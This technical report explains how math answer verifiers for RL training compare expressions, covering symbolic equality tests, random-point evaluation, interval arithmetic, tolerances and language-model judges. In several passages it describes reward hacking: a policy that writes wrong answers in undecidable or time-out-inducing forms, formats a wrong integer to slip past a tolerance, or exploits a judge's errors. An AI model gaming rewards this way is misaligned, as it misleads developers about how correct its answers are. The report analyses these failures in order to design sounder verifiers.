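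Suppose the list initially contains no relation between $a$ and $b$, so $2a-b$ does not reduce to 0. Calcium also cannot certify that the list is complete. The interval for the value is extremely narrow but contains 0, so it does not settle whether the value is exactly 0. Calcium then uses the LLL algorithm to search for relations with integer coefficients between the logarithms, and finds the candidate $2a-b=0$.

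Calcium proves the candidate relation much as Richardson's test would. It uses its complete equality test for algebraic numbers to check that $(\sqrt2+\sqrt3)^2$ divided by $5+2\sqrt6$ is exactly 1, then computes an interval for $(2a-b)/(2\pi i)$ and confirms that 0 is the only integer in it. It adds the relation to its list. On the next pass, $2a-b$ reduces to 0 and Calcium returns True.

The same relation helps with matrix $B$. Once the logarithms cancel, only $e^{-1000}$ is left, and a low-precision interval can exclude 0. A program that only compared digits would have to compute both logarithms to about 435 decimal places to detect any difference.

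Calcium's third verdict covers both equal and unequal numbers. Johansson tested a determinant that was zero, and Calcium returned True. He then changed the matrix by roughly $e^{-1000}$, and it returned False. After a change of roughly $e^{-10000}$, it reported that it was unable to decide, although the determinant was not zero. In another test, he applied the matrix exponential and then the matrix logarithm to

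$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

which should give back the original matrix. Calcium could not confirm this, although it did for a similar matrix.

Calcium cannot decide every comparison, even if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Its search handles logarithms and exponentials well but, according to the paper, can miss relations when expressions contain nested forms such as $e^{\log z}$ or $\sqrt{z^2}$. When it cannot decide, its Python version raises an error instead of returning a value, so a programmer cannot mistake the result for False. According to the paper, Mathematica and Maple presumably use similar methods, but the details are undocumented, so it is unclear to what extent they prove their answers.

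The table compares the tests for two constants.

| Test | What leads to "equal" | What leads to "different" | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SymPy `==` | Identical trees | Different trees | Always returns a verdict |
| SymPy `simplify(a - b)` | The difference becomes 0 | No test for this | A non-zero expression |
| SymPy `equals` | Symbolic proof | Mostly numerical evaluation | None |
| Mathematica `Equal` | Simple symbolic methods | Numerical evaluation | The equation, unchanged |
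| Mathematica `PossibleZeroQ` | Symbolic or numerical signs of zero | No such signs | Always returns a verdict |
| Calcium | Proved relations | Intervals or a complete list of relations | Unknown |

### Square roots, logarithms and missing points

Some verdicts are wrong for the question even though the software has made no mathematical error. This usually happens because the verifier does not apply the question's restrictions on a variable's values.

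$\sqrt{x^2}$ equals $x$ if $x$ is positive, but for $x=-3$ it equals 3. If $x$ is a length in the question, a response of $\sqrt{x^2}$ is correct when the reference answer is $x$. In Wolfram Research's documentation, `PossibleZeroQ` returns False for $\sqrt{x^2}-x$ by default and True once the user specifies that the real part of $x$ is positive.

SymPy treats a variable as a complex number unless the program declares otherwise, and it makes only simplifications that hold for all complex numbers. *Simplifying expressions in SymPy* (2026) illustrates this with $\sqrt{x-1}\sqrt{x+1}$ and $\sqrt{x^2-1}$. At $x=-2$ the first expression is $i\sqrt3\times i=-\sqrt3$, while the second is $+\sqrt3$. SymPy therefore leaves the product as it is, but combines the roots if the program declares $x$ real and nonnegative.

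A missing assumption can make a checker reject a correct answer instead of leaving it undecided. If the checker isn't told that $x \ge 0$ and `equals` substitutes a negative number into $\sqrt{x^2}-x$, it finds a nonzero difference and returns False. A fallback that re-examines only undecided answers would not catch this false negative.

The logarithm rule $\log(ab)=\log a+\log b$ holds for positive numbers, but in general the two sides can differ by a multiple of $2\pi i$. With $a=b=-1$, the left side is $\log1=0$ and the right side is $2\pi i$. In an example in SymPy's *Core*, the program splits $\log(ab)$ after the user declares both variables positive.

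Changing one sign in the running example makes the equality false. Since $(\sqrt2-\sqrt3)^2=5-2\sqrt6$, a rule that ignores the sign of $\sqrt2-\sqrt3$ would equate $2\log(\sqrt2-\sqrt3)$ with $\log(5-2\sqrt6)$. But $\sqrt2-\sqrt3$ is negative, so its logarithm has an imaginary part of $\pi$ and the two expressions differ by $2\pi i$. Calcium's interval check would detect this by finding the integer 1 instead of 0.

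Declaring assumptions can also cause errors, because SymPy treats two variables with the same name but different assumptions as different variables. If a verifier declares $x$ positive when it parses the reference but not when it parses the response, it will judge a response of $x$ unequal to a reference of $x$. SymPy's documentation shows that the sum of two such variables prints as `z + z`, which makes the mistake hard to spot. A verifier can avoid it by creating each variable once, with the assumptions that the question supports, and using that variable to parse both answers.

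Cancelling common factors can cause the opposite error, accepting an answer that loses a restriction. SymPy's tutorial simplifies

$$\frac{x^3+x^2-x-1}{x^2+2x+1}$$

to $x-1$, although the original expression has no value at $x=-1$. Mathematicians call such a gap a removable singularity. Most questions that ask for a simplified form ignore it, and accepting $x-1$ is then right. If the domain matters, the verifier has to compare the excluded points before simplification removes them.

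### Time limits

Even a comparison that would eventually succeed may take too long for training. In a 2020 benchmark, *Calcium* tested whether each system could prove that applying a Fourier transform and then its inverse to a list of numbers returns the original list. SymPy took 9.9 seconds for a list of 16 whole numbers and failed for a list of 20. Calcium took less than a thousandth of a second in both cases. Johansson's talk also mentions a SageMath user who was comparing two very long expressions containing roots and stopped the computation after six hours. Calcium proved the expressions equal in 8.5 seconds.

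The `equals` method in SymPy can also hang. According to a comment in its source code, computing a minimal polynomial can take a long time. The comment marks the place for a condition to prevent this, but the condition there is `True`.

Verifiers therefore stop each comparison after a fixed time, commonly five seconds. That is the default in `MathRubric`, a reward component in the Verifiers library that runs Math-Verify on up to 50 answers at once. CAMEL-AI's math verifier allows 30 seconds. Each DeepSeek-R1 training step had 512 rollouts, so if every comparison ran to the limit, 50 parallel workers would need 11 rounds. These would take 55 seconds with a five-second limit and five and a half minutes with a 30-second one. Few comparisons take that long, but a training step usually cannot finish until the slowest comparison has finished.

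A time limit also makes the reward depend on the computer. The same pair of answers may pass on an idle computer and time out on a busy one, so two identical rollouts can receive different rewards.

MathRubric returns a reward of 0 when time runs out or parsing fails, the same as for a wrong answer. It records ordinary timeouts only in its debugging log, so a developer who has not turned on that log sees only a lower average reward. Beyond 120 seconds, it logs a warning.

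The reward given to undecided answers changes what the policy learns. Suppose that three of eight rollouts end in $\log(5+2\sqrt6)$, one ends in $2\log(\sqrt2+\sqrt3)$, and four are wrong. The verifier accepts the three that match the reference, rejects the four wrong ones, and cannot decide on $2\log(\sqrt2+\sqrt3)$. The table gives the GRPO advantages under three ways of handling undecided answers.

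| Treatment of the undecided answer | Matching answers | Undecided answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Leave it out of the group | +1.15 | None | −0.87 |
| Reward 1 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |

When the software cannot decide whether an answer is correct, a reward of 0 makes the answer less likely even if it is correct. Excluding such answers from training prevents this, but the policy can then avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by writing it in a form that the software cannot handle. A reward of 1 would be worse, because the policy could then receive the full reward for any expression complicated enough to exceed the time limit.

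A verifier can reduce the problem by first computing a few digits of both answers. It can then reject most wrong answers immediately and save the slow symbolic methods for pairs that agree numerically. SymPy's `equals` instead simplifies the difference before computing its digits, so a plainly wrong but complicated answer can time out during simplification. The verifier should also record undecided answers separately from rejections, so that the developer can measure its coverage (the share of inputs on which it returns a verdict) and read the undecided answers to find out how many are correct.

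## Numerical comparison by evaluating at points

A verifier can also compare two formulas without rewriting either of them. It substitutes numbers for the variables, evaluates both formulas and checks whether the results agree. Suppose the reference answer is 1 and the response is

$$\frac{\sinh\left(\log\left(x+\sqrt{x^2+1}\right)\right)}{x}$$

where $\sinh u=(e^u-e^{-u})/2$. To simplify this, a program has to find the right steps in the right order: write sinh with exponentials, cancel them against the logarithm, and clear the root from a denominator. Evaluating the formula at $x=2$ takes no such search, and the result is 1.

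*ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2025), a benchmark of 35,368 symbolic problems, makes problems harder by inserting expressions like this one that equal 1. SymPy failed to recognise two of the five hardest kinds, so the benchmark checks answers numerically as well as with `simplify`. It substitutes random values for the variables five times and requires the answer and the reference to differ by less than 0.002% each time. This check matches $\tfrac12\sqrt x$ with $e^{\frac12(\log x-2\log2)}$, which is how Mathematica writes the same answer. For antiderivatives, the five differences only have to equal each other, which allows for the constant of integration.

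Evaluation is also fast. In *ERBench*, a benchmark for programs that discover equations, Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) tested SymPy and numerical evaluation on pairs of physics formulas. Both classified every pair correctly, but SymPy took 2.55 seconds on average, while evaluation at 1,000 random points took 0.03 seconds. The test was easy because the unequal pairs were made by replacing a variable $x$ with $x+1$, which usually changes the value almost everywhere. Their check also accepts two formulas whose ratio is constant. That suits equation discovery, but an answer verifier using the same check would accept $2x$ when the correct answer is $x$.

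### The Schwartz–Zippel bound

For polynomials, there is a limit on how often a random point can fail to reveal a difference. Let $f$ be a nonzero polynomial of degree $d$, where the degree of a term is the sum of its exponents, and let $S$ be a finite set of numbers. If a program picks each variable independently and uniformly from $S$, then

$$\Pr[f=0]\le\frac{d}{|S|}$$

This is the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. With one variable it holds because $f$ has at most $d$ roots, so at most $d$ of the $|S|$ choices can hit one. With more variables, let $k$ be the highest power of $x_1$ in $f$, and write

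$$f=x_1^k\,g(x_2,\dots,x_n)+\text{terms with lower powers of }x_1$$

Here $g$ is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most $d-k$ with one variable fewer. We pick $x_2,\dots,x_n$ first. If the bound holds for $n-1$ variables, $g$ vanishes with probability at most $(d-k)/|S|$. If $g$ does not vanish, $f$ is a polynomial of degree $k$ in $x_1$ alone, and a random $x_1$ is a root with probability at most $k/|S|$. The two bounds add up to $d/|S|$, and repeating the argument extends the result to any number of variables.

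To compare two polynomials, a verifier applies the bound to their difference. It can avoid both rounding and huge numbers by working modulo a prime $p$, which means keeping only the remainder after division by $p$. The lemma still holds, with all $p$ remainders as the set $S$. If $p = 2^{61}-1$, about $2.3\times10^{18}$, a nonzero difference of degree 20 evaluates to zero at one random point with probability at most $20/(2.3\times10^{18}) \approx 8.7\times10^{-18}$. The probability that it evaluates to zero at two independent random points is below $10^{-34}$.

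The actual risk of missing an error is often smaller than the bound. Suppose a response expands $(x+1)^{20}$ but gives the coefficient of $x^{10}$ as 184,755 instead of 184,756. The difference between the correct expansion and the response is $x^{10}$, which is zero only at $x=0$, so the check misses the mistake only at that point.

Evaluating a polynomial can also take far less computation than multiplying out its brackets. A product of 40 brackets, each the sum of two variables that appear in no other bracket, has over a trillion terms when expanded, but evaluating it takes 40 additions and 39 multiplications. Random evaluation never rejects a correct answer, because equal polynomials agree at every point.

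A verifier that always uses the same prime can accept a wrong answer. For example, the response $x+2305843009213693951$ matches the reference $x$ at every point modulo $2^{61}-1$, because the added number is the prime itself. A verifier can avoid this problem by picking the prime at random from a large range.

In *Fast, training-free simplification of spinor-helicity amplitudes*, Fei and Liu (2026) used such a test to check simplified formulas from particle physics. The formulas are quotients of polynomials, so the program cross-multiplies before comparing, and it replaces any point where a denominator is zero. Two formulas pass if they agree at 16 points modulo each of two 31-bit primes. If the program cannot find enough valid points, it reports the comparison as inconclusive.

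The variables in their formulas must obey conservation of momentum. The program picks most of them at random and solves linear equations for the rest, so every test point satisfies the condition. A verifier can do the same for a question that states a condition such as $x+y=1$, by picking $x$ and setting $y=1-x$. If it picked both at random, it would reject the correct response $1-2xy$ when the reference is $x^2+y^2$.

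### Adding exponentials

Arithmetic modulo a prime has no obvious counterpart to $e^x$. Li and Wu (2025), in *Identity Testing for Circuits with Exponentiation Gates*, found a substitute that keeps the rule $e^{x+y}=e^xe^y$. They applied it to software that speeds up neural networks by replacing parts with equivalent, faster ones.

The method uses two primes, $p$ and $q$, such that $q$ divides $p-1$, and replaces $e$ with a number $a$ for which $a^q=1$ modulo $p$. It computes exponents modulo $q$ and everything else modulo $p$. For example, $q=5$, $p=11$ and $a=3$ work because $3^5=243$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 11. With $x=3$ and $y=4$, the exponent $x+y=7$ reduces to 2, so $a^{x+y}$ is $3^2=9$. The product $a^x a^y$ has the same value, since $3^3$ reduces to 5, $3^4$ reduces to 4, and $5 \cdot 4=20$ reduces to 9.

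Li and Wu proved that, for large enough primes, this test never rejects a true identity. The chance of missing a difference depends on the number $k$ of exponential terms. For a sum of such terms, it is at most about

$$q^{-1/(k-1)}$$

plus a part that is negligible for large $q$. For a 61-bit $q$ and five terms, this is about 1 in 39,000. For 31 terms it rises to 24%, though 20 independent repetitions bring that below one in a trillion.

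They conjecture that the true risk does not worsen in this way, and that a single evaluation catches at least a fixed share of differences even when there are many terms. This would follow from an unproved statement about how many roots a polynomial with few terms can have among the powers of $a$. The method also does not cover nested exponentials, such as $e^{e^x}$, and has no counterpart for sines or logarithms.

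### Real functions

For those functions, the verifier has to use real or complex numbers. A function is analytic if, around every point of its domain, it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials, exponentials and sines are analytic, and so are logarithms and square roots where their arguments are positive. Sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are analytic too.

Mityagin (2015), in *The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function*, gives a short proof that the zeros of a real analytic function on a connected open domain have measure zero unless the function is zero everywhere. This means zero total length in one dimension and zero total area in two. So if two real analytic functions differ on such a domain, evaluating them at a point picked at random from a continuous range in it will show the difference with probability 1, provided the arithmetic is exact.

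The zeros of a nonzero analytic function of one variable cannot accumulate at a point inside its domain. If they did, every coefficient of the power series at that point would be zero. The function would then be zero nearby and, by repeating the argument, on the whole domain. *The probability of entanglement* (2007) extends this to several variables by cutting a small region into parallel lines. The zeros on each line are isolated points, so together they fill no volume.

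Unlike the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, this result gives no bound for a particular finite set of points. The function $\sin\pi x$ is not zero, but it vanishes at every integer, so a verifier that tests only small integers will accept it as equal to 0. If the question says $n$ is an integer, $\cos\pi n$ and $(-1)^n$ are equal, but a test at $n=0.5$ would wrongly mark them as different. The verifier should draw its points from the domain in the question.

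### Absolute values, narrow domains and rounding

The guarantee does not hold for expressions with absolute values, because the absolute value function is not analytic at zero. The functions $|x-100|$ and $100-x$ agree for every $x$ up to 100, so no number of test points between 0 and 10 can distinguish them. Test points can also miss the difference between zero and the function in the proof of Richardson's theorem, which can be zero everywhere except in a tiny region.

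Two answers or programs can differ only at single points. In *RACER*, Vu and Tan (2026) looked for errors in GPU kernels (small programs for graphics processors) by comparing them algebraically with trusted versions. One kernel was supposed to keep an input only if $|x|>\lambda$ but also kept inputs with $|x|=\lambda$. Random testing would almost never pick such an input. Evaluating at random points likewise fails to distinguish the answer $x>2$ from $x\ge2$, so a verifier has to compare the endpoints of intervals directly.

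The theorem also requires the domain to be connected. The formula $\arctan x+\arctan(1/x)$ is analytic except at $x=0$, and it equals $\pi/2$ for positive $x$ and $-\pi/2$ for negative $x$. A verifier that tests only positive numbers will accept $\pi/2$ as a simplification on the whole domain. The verifier needs at least one test point on each side of $x=0$.

Some domains are hard to find by random sampling. The formula $\log\left(5-\sqrt{x^2+y^2}\right)$ has a real value only inside a circle of radius 5, which covers about 0.2% of the square where $x$ and $y$ range from −100 to 100. To generate data from such formulas, Kahlmeyer and colleagues first search for one valid point, then widen a box around it step by step, checking new points each time, until it can grow no further.

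Missing values can also cause false negatives. *Exhaustive Symbolic Integration* (2026) groups functions with the same derivative by comparing values at 60 random points, and equal expressions can end up in different groups if one of them cannot be evaluated at some point. In one run the program evaluated 150,388 functions and failed on 432, a coverage of 99.7%. The paper puts the expected chance of a false match at under $10^{-600}$ per pair. This estimate is for typical functions and would be unreliable for a pair such as $|x-100|$ and $100-x$, which are equal for all $x \le 100$.

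Rounding affects even well-behaved functions. Ordinary double-precision numbers hold about 16 significant digits, and Li and Wu point out that this can make equal expressions look different and different expressions look equal. The expressions $(1-\cos x)/x^2$ and $2\sin^2(x/2)/x^2$ are equal. At $x=10^{-8}$ both should be close to 0.5, but $\cos x$ rounds to exactly 1, so the first evaluates to 0. Conversely, $\tanh x$ never equals 1, but it rounds to 1 for $x \ge 20$.

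Verifiers accept small differences to allow for rounding, so they can miss real errors smaller than the tolerance. For example, *ASyMOB*'s tolerance of 0.002% is too loose to distinguish $x^2$ from $x^2+\log x$ when $x$ is above about 600. Vu and Tan found 82 bugs in 2,408 kernels, and six of the bugs produced errors smaller than the tolerance that a correct kernel needs. One kernel added a small constant instead of subtracting it. By their count, even an ideal tester that compared outputs at sampled inputs could have detected only 47 of the 82 bugs.

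Most of these problems are easy to fix by computing with more digits, choosing points of moderate size, and spreading them across the whole domain. The verifier should also use the same points for all rollouts on a problem, so that identical answers always get the same reward.

### How many digits a constant needs

If the answers are constants, there is no variable to vary, and the verifier can only compute more digits. Occasionally it needs a surprising number of them. The value of $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$ is

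$$262537412640768743.99999999999925\ldots$$

Distinguishing $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$ from the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 takes about 30 significant digits. *Zero-testing, witness conjectures and differential diophantine approximation* (van der Hoeven, 2001) uses the cube root of $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$ as an example. The cube root exceeds 640,320 by about $6\times10^{-10}$, a difference that first appears in the sixteenth significant digit, which is about the limit of double precision.

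Van der Hoeven asked how many digits are enough for an expression of a given size. The size $n$ is the number of nodes in the expression's tree. The expressions may contain arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms, but every intermediate value must lie between $1/N$ and $N$ in absolute value for some fixed $N$, because huge intermediate values can hide differences at almost any depth. He proposed two "witness conjectures" about a nonzero value $x$. In the strong version there is a constant $K$, depending only on $N$, such that

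$$|x|>e^{-Kn}$$

In the weak version the bound is $e^{-K^n}$.

The strong version would have made zero-testing easy. If $K$ were 2, an expression with 40 nodes would be either exactly zero or larger than $e^{-80}$, so about 35 decimal places would be enough to tell which. The weak version would be of little practical use, because the same expression would need about 480 billion decimal places.

Five years later, van der Hoeven (2006), in *Counterexamples to Witness Conjectures*, refuted the strong version for exponentials of numbers no larger than 1 in absolute value. The counterexample starts from the function

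$$\Phi(z)=2\log\left(1-\log\left(1-\tfrac z2\right)\right)-z$$

The terms in $z$ and $z^2$ cancel in the power series of $\Phi$, leaving $z^3/24$ plus smaller terms. Applying $\Phi$ to a small number therefore cubes it and divides by about 24. Because $z$ appears twice in the formula, applying $\Phi$ to its own result roughly doubles the length of the expression. The table shows the results for a starting value of ½.

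| Times $\Phi$ is applied | Logarithms in the expression | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0057 |
| 2 | 6 | $7.7\times10^{-9}$ |
| 3 | 14 | $1.9\times10^{-26}$ |
| 4 | 30 | $2.8\times10^{-79}$ |

The number of digits needed triples at each step while the size only doubles, so no fixed multiple of the size is enough. If the expressions may also contain algebraic numbers, a similar construction rules out every bound that is a power of $n$, but it does not refute the weak conjecture.

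Such an expression is unlikely to appear in an honest attempt at a school or competition problem, but as a counterexample it rules out the simplest way to turn numerical agreement into proof.

### Proving a difference with intervals

Numerical disagreement can be made into proof. Interval arithmetic replaces each number by a lower and an upper bound that certainly enclose it. The rules for addition and subtraction are

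$$[a,b]+[c,d]=[a+c,\,b+d]\qquad[a,b]-[c,d]=[a-d,\,b-c]$$

To multiply two intervals, the program computes all four products of their endpoints and keeps the smallest and largest. For an increasing function such as $e^x$, it applies the function to both endpoints. It rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so rounding can widen an interval but never exclude the true value.

Suppose the reference is $\pi$ and the response is $\sqrt2+\sqrt3$, which is about 3.146. With two decimal places, $\sqrt2$ is in [1.41, 1.42] and $\sqrt3$ is in [1.73, 1.74], so the response is in [3.14, 3.16]. Since $\pi$ is in [3.14, 3.15], the response minus the reference is in [−0.01, 0.02]. This interval contains 0, so the answers could still be equal. With three decimal places, the response is in [3.146, 3.148] and $\pi$ is in [3.141, 3.142]. The difference is then in [0.004, 0.007], which excludes 0, so the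 answers differ.

If the reference were $\sqrt{5+2\sqrt6}$, which equals the response, the interval would contain 0 at every precision. The verifier would then have to prove equality symbolically or accept the numerical agreement as evidence.

Intervals can also prove that two functions differ, since one point where their values differ is enough. The inputs must be exact, such as 3/7, or intervals that enclose the exact values. An ordinary floating-point comparison can't prove that the functions are equal or that they differ. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a checker that tests equations numerically while a language model is still reasoning. It returns "holds", "fails", "not evaluable" or "timeout", and interrupts the model only after "fails". The paper notes that "holds" means numerical agreement, not proof.

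### Tolerances that accept wrong integers

Many verifiers accept an answer $a$ for a reference $b$ if

$$|a-b|\le r\,|b|$$

where $r$ is the relative tolerance. With $r=0.0001$, this allows a difference of 0.01%. If $b$ is a positive integer and $a=b+1$, the left side is 1, and the condition becomes $1\le0.0001\,b$, or

$$b\ge10{,}000$$

The verifier therefore accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000, and it accepts any off-by-one answer when the reference is larger. Xin's audit found this threshold in practice. Some programs multiply the tolerance by the larger of the two numbers instead of by the reference, so they also accept 10,000 when the reference is 9,999.

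With a relative tolerance $r$, a verifier accepts an error of size $m$ when the reference answer is at least $m/r$. If the reference is 184,756, the number of ways to choose 10 objects from 20, a tolerance of 0.01% allows a difference of up to 18.5, so the verifier accepts 36 wrong integers. Forgetting to exclude one case is a common mistake in counting problems, and here it would earn the full reward. A smaller tolerance only raises the reference value at which an error of 1 passes, to 50,000 for a tolerance of 0.002% and to a million for one in a million. Developers who test a verifier on AIME problems will not notice the fault, because AIME answers never exceed 999.

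Adding an exact comparison before the tolerant one does not prevent wrong answers from being accepted if the verifier accepts any answer that passes at least one test. Meta's *CWM* (2025), an open language model for research on code, was trained with a reward that accepted an answer if either Math-Verify or a verifier developed by the CWM team accepted it. The team's verifier includes floating-point evaluation among its methods. Accepting an answer from either verifier reduces false negatives, because a correct answer goes unrewarded only if both reject it, but it also rewards any wrong answer that either one accepts.

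Even with the tolerance set to zero, a program that stores integers in double precision can accept a wrong answer. Above $2^{53}$, or about nine quadrillion, that format cannot represent odd numbers, so 9,007,199,254,740,993 is stored as 9,007,199,254,740,992. Exact comparison requires arbitrary-precision integers, which Python uses by default.

### Tolerances that reject rounded decimals

The same tolerance of 0.0001 is too strict for many rounded decimals. If a dataset stores 2/3 as 0.67, a response of 2/3 differs from the reference by 0.5%, fifty times the tolerance, and the verifier rejects it. Rounding a number to $s$ significant digits can change it by up to $5\times10^{-s}$ of its value, so a tolerance of 0.0001 is certain to cover the rounding only if the stored answer has at least five significant digits.

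Relative tolerance fails when the reference is 0, because the allowed error is a multiple of the reference and is therefore also 0. In double precision, $\sin\pi$ evaluates to about $1.2\times10^{-16}$, so a verifier that uses only relative tolerance rejects $\sin\pi$ as an answer even though it is correct.

For a stored reference with $k$ decimal places, an absolute tolerance of half a unit in the last place, $0.5\times10^{-k}$, works better. With two places this is 0.005, so 2/3 matches 0.67. The wrong answer 0.673 also matches, and no tolerance can accept 2/3 and reject 0.673, because 0.673 is closer to 0.67. Storing the exact value as well, and rounding it only when the question asks for rounding, fixes this.

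### Choosing the comparison

If a question defines one exact answer, the verifier should compare answers exactly. It should use an absolute tolerance if the question specifies a number of decimal places, and a relative tolerance if the question specifies significant digits or the answer is a measured quantity. The table applies these rules to common types of answer.

| Reference answer | Comparison |
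|---|---|
| Integer | Exact, with whole numbers of unlimited size |
| Fraction or exact decimal | Exact, with both answers as fractions |
| Constant with roots, π or logarithms | Intervals to reject; symbolic proof, or agreement to about 50 digits, to accept |
| Polynomial or quotient of polynomials | Exact, at random points modulo a large random prime |
| Other formula | Relative, with high precision, at points in every part of the domain |
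| Decimal with $k$ places | Absolute, $0.5\times10^{-k}$ |
| Measurement with $s$ significant digits | Relative, $5\times10^{-s}$, with a small absolute tolerance if the answer may be 0 |
| Interval or inequality | Exact, including whether each endpoint belongs to the set |

The verifier should choose the row based on the question and the reference answer, never on the form of the response. Otherwise a policy could write a wrong count of 10,001 as "10001.0", and the verifier would treat it as a slightly inaccurate measurement.

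## Handing undecided answers to a language model or a proof checker

Some correct answers fail every test described so far because a program cannot read them. One question asks which clock shows the correct time more often, one that is a minute slow or one that has stopped. The reference answer is a full sentence about the stopped clock, and a model answered "stopped", so there are no formulas to compare. Xu and colleagues, who give this example, found that a rule-based verifier rejected correct answers most often because the answer or the reference contained words. A language model can read both answers and the question, so developers often add one to the verifier as a judge.

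### Sending rejected answers to a judge

Many designs use a cascade, in which rules check every answer and the judge checks only the answers that the rules did not accept. These designs keep the rules because they are fast and rarely accept wrong answers to ordinary questions.

A designer could restrict the judge further, to answers that the rules left undecided. This would exclude answers whose values numerical evaluation has proved different from the reference, but some of those are correct and differ only because of units or rounding. For example, one dataset stores 6.46 as the answer to a question whose exact answer is 84/13 days. A judge given the question can accept 84/13.

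The error rates of a cascade follow from those of its parts. Suppose the rules have false negative rate $a$ and false positive rate $b$. Of the answers they reject, the judge accepts a share $s$ of the correct ones and a share $t$ of the wrong ones. For the whole cascade,

$$\text{false negative rate}=a(1-s)\qquad\text{false positive rate}=b+(1-b)\,t$$

The judge can only add acceptances, so the share of correct answers rejected falls and the share of wrong answers accepted rises. The invented verifier from the start of this report has $a$ = 15% and $b$ = 1%. Adding a judge that accepts $s$ = 80% of the correct answers it sees and $t$ = 2% of the wrong ones brings both error rates to about 3%. Among 1,000 responses of which 400 are correct, the number of wrong verdicts falls from 66 to about 30. If only 20 of the 1,000 are correct, the number rises from about 13 to about 30, and precision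 drops from 63% to 40%, so most of the rewards go to wrong answers.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of their study of verifier pitfalls, tested a cascade in which Math-Verify passed the answers it didn't accept to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model not trained as a judge. Math-Verify alone accepted 93.5% of correct answers to DeepScaleR problems. The judge recognised half of the remaining 6.5%, which raised recall to 96.8% but lowered precision from 99.5% to 98.6%. Without Math-Verify, the judge accepted only 77.4% of the correct answers, because small models can overthink simple comparisons.

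A cascade cannot withdraw a reward that the rules have given. This matters little for short answers, where the rules have a precision of about 99%, but it matters for complicated ones. For *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, researchers at Meta and elsewhere sampled 200 answers on which Math-Verify disagreed with OpenAI's model o3. Two people labelled each answer, and they agreed on 168. Math-Verify had accepted 93 of these, and by the human labels 88 of the 93 were wrong. A cascade would have rewarded all 88. The sample contains only disagreements, so it does not show how often Math-Verify accepts wrong answers overall. Still, for matrices, piecewise functions and similar answers, the judge should check acceptances as well.

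### TinyV and xVerify

TinyV is a small language model that rechecks answers rejected by the rules. Xu and colleagues used it when they compared easily checked training questions with hard-to-check ones. They fine-tuned it from a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. It takes the question, the reference answer and the rejected answer, and outputs "True" or "False". Some of its training examples are real answers that the rules had rejected, labelled by two other language models. Others are answers that a 72-billion-parameter model rewrote with different formatting, numerical approximations or equivalent expressions. The full collection has 638,000 examples, and the researchers used 159,000 of them, half correct and half wrong. A judge trained on equal halves may be too lenient on hard problems, where nearly all rejected answers are wrong.

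Adding TinyV to the rule-based verifier raised average accuracy on four tests by 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of the gain came from HardVerify-Math. On the other three tests, the average gain was 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The true benefit on those three tests may be larger, because the rule-based verifier graded them and would have rejected some correct answers in unusual forms.

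TinyV adds only 6% to the time of a training step because it writes a single word. A version trained to reason before it answers produced policies that were about equally good, but the training run took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7.

*xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of 14 judge models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each model reads the whole response, so it has to find the final answer as well as compare it with the reference answer. The 43,204 training examples cover mathematics, multiple-choice, short-answer and classification questions. GPT-4o labelled every example twice, and people checked the harder mathematics problems and the cases where the two labels differed. GPT-4o also rewrote mathematical answers in three to five forms so that the models would learn to recognise equivalent answers.

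On the mathematics questions in the test set, Math-Verify correctly judged 86.7% of responses, and the xVerify models 94.6% to 96.6%. The best xVerify model made about a quarter as many errors as Math-Verify. Over all question types the gap is much wider, 65.9% against about 97%, but that comparison is unfair to Math-Verify because the test includes tasks it wasn't designed for, such as classifying news articles by topic.

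GPT-4o scored 95.8% on the mathematics questions. Using it to judge all 6,122 test responses cost $13.09. At that price, the more than five million rewards in DeepSeek-R1's training would have cost about $11,000, and each training step would have had to wait for an outside service. A small judge that runs on the developer's own hardware avoids both the fee and the wait.

### Why a more accurate judge may not train a better policy

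Huang and colleagues tested whether a judge that removes most of a verifier's errors also greatly improves the policy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR with Math-Verify alone and with Math-Verify followed by different judges. The table shows each judge's precision and recall on the answers Math-Verify rejected, and the policy's average score on six mathematics tests at its best point in training.

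| Judge behind Math-Verify | Precision | Recall | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 70% | 50% | 57.3 |
| The same model after fine-tuning as a judge | 69% | 58% | 55.6 |
| general-verifier, a trained 1.5B judge | 90% | 80% | 57.0 |

The untrained judge raised the policy's score by 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. Fine-tuning the judge raised its recall but removed most of that gain, because the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge's errors. The general-verifier was far more accurate but did no better than the untrained judge. With one run per judge, a difference of 0.3 points is not meaningful, but the table shows no evidence that a judge's accuracy on stored answers predicts the result of training.

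One reason is that a judge has few verdicts to change. On DeepScaleR, the cascade raised recall by only about three points because most answers are numbers, which the rules already handle. The benefit should be larger where the rules miss more correct answers. On WebInstruct-Verified, a general science dataset where Math-Verify recognises only 47% of correct answers, the cascade's advantage grew to 3.6 points.

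*Reasoning over mathematical objects* provides a stronger test. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which averaged 13.3 before training, with three verifiers on two datasets, DeepScaleR and their own Principia Collection. The Principia Collection has 248,748 synthetic graduate-level problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. GPT-OSS-120B is a general language model from OpenAI.

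| Verifier | Score after DeepScaleR | Score after Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

Replacing the rules with a large model added 1.8 points when answers were easy to check and 15.5 points when they were complicated. GPT-OSS-120B had also produced the reference answers in the Principia Collection, by majority vote over eight attempts, which may have made its verdicts more consistent with them. But the final scores come from separate tests, most of which have references from other sources, so the policy did improve.

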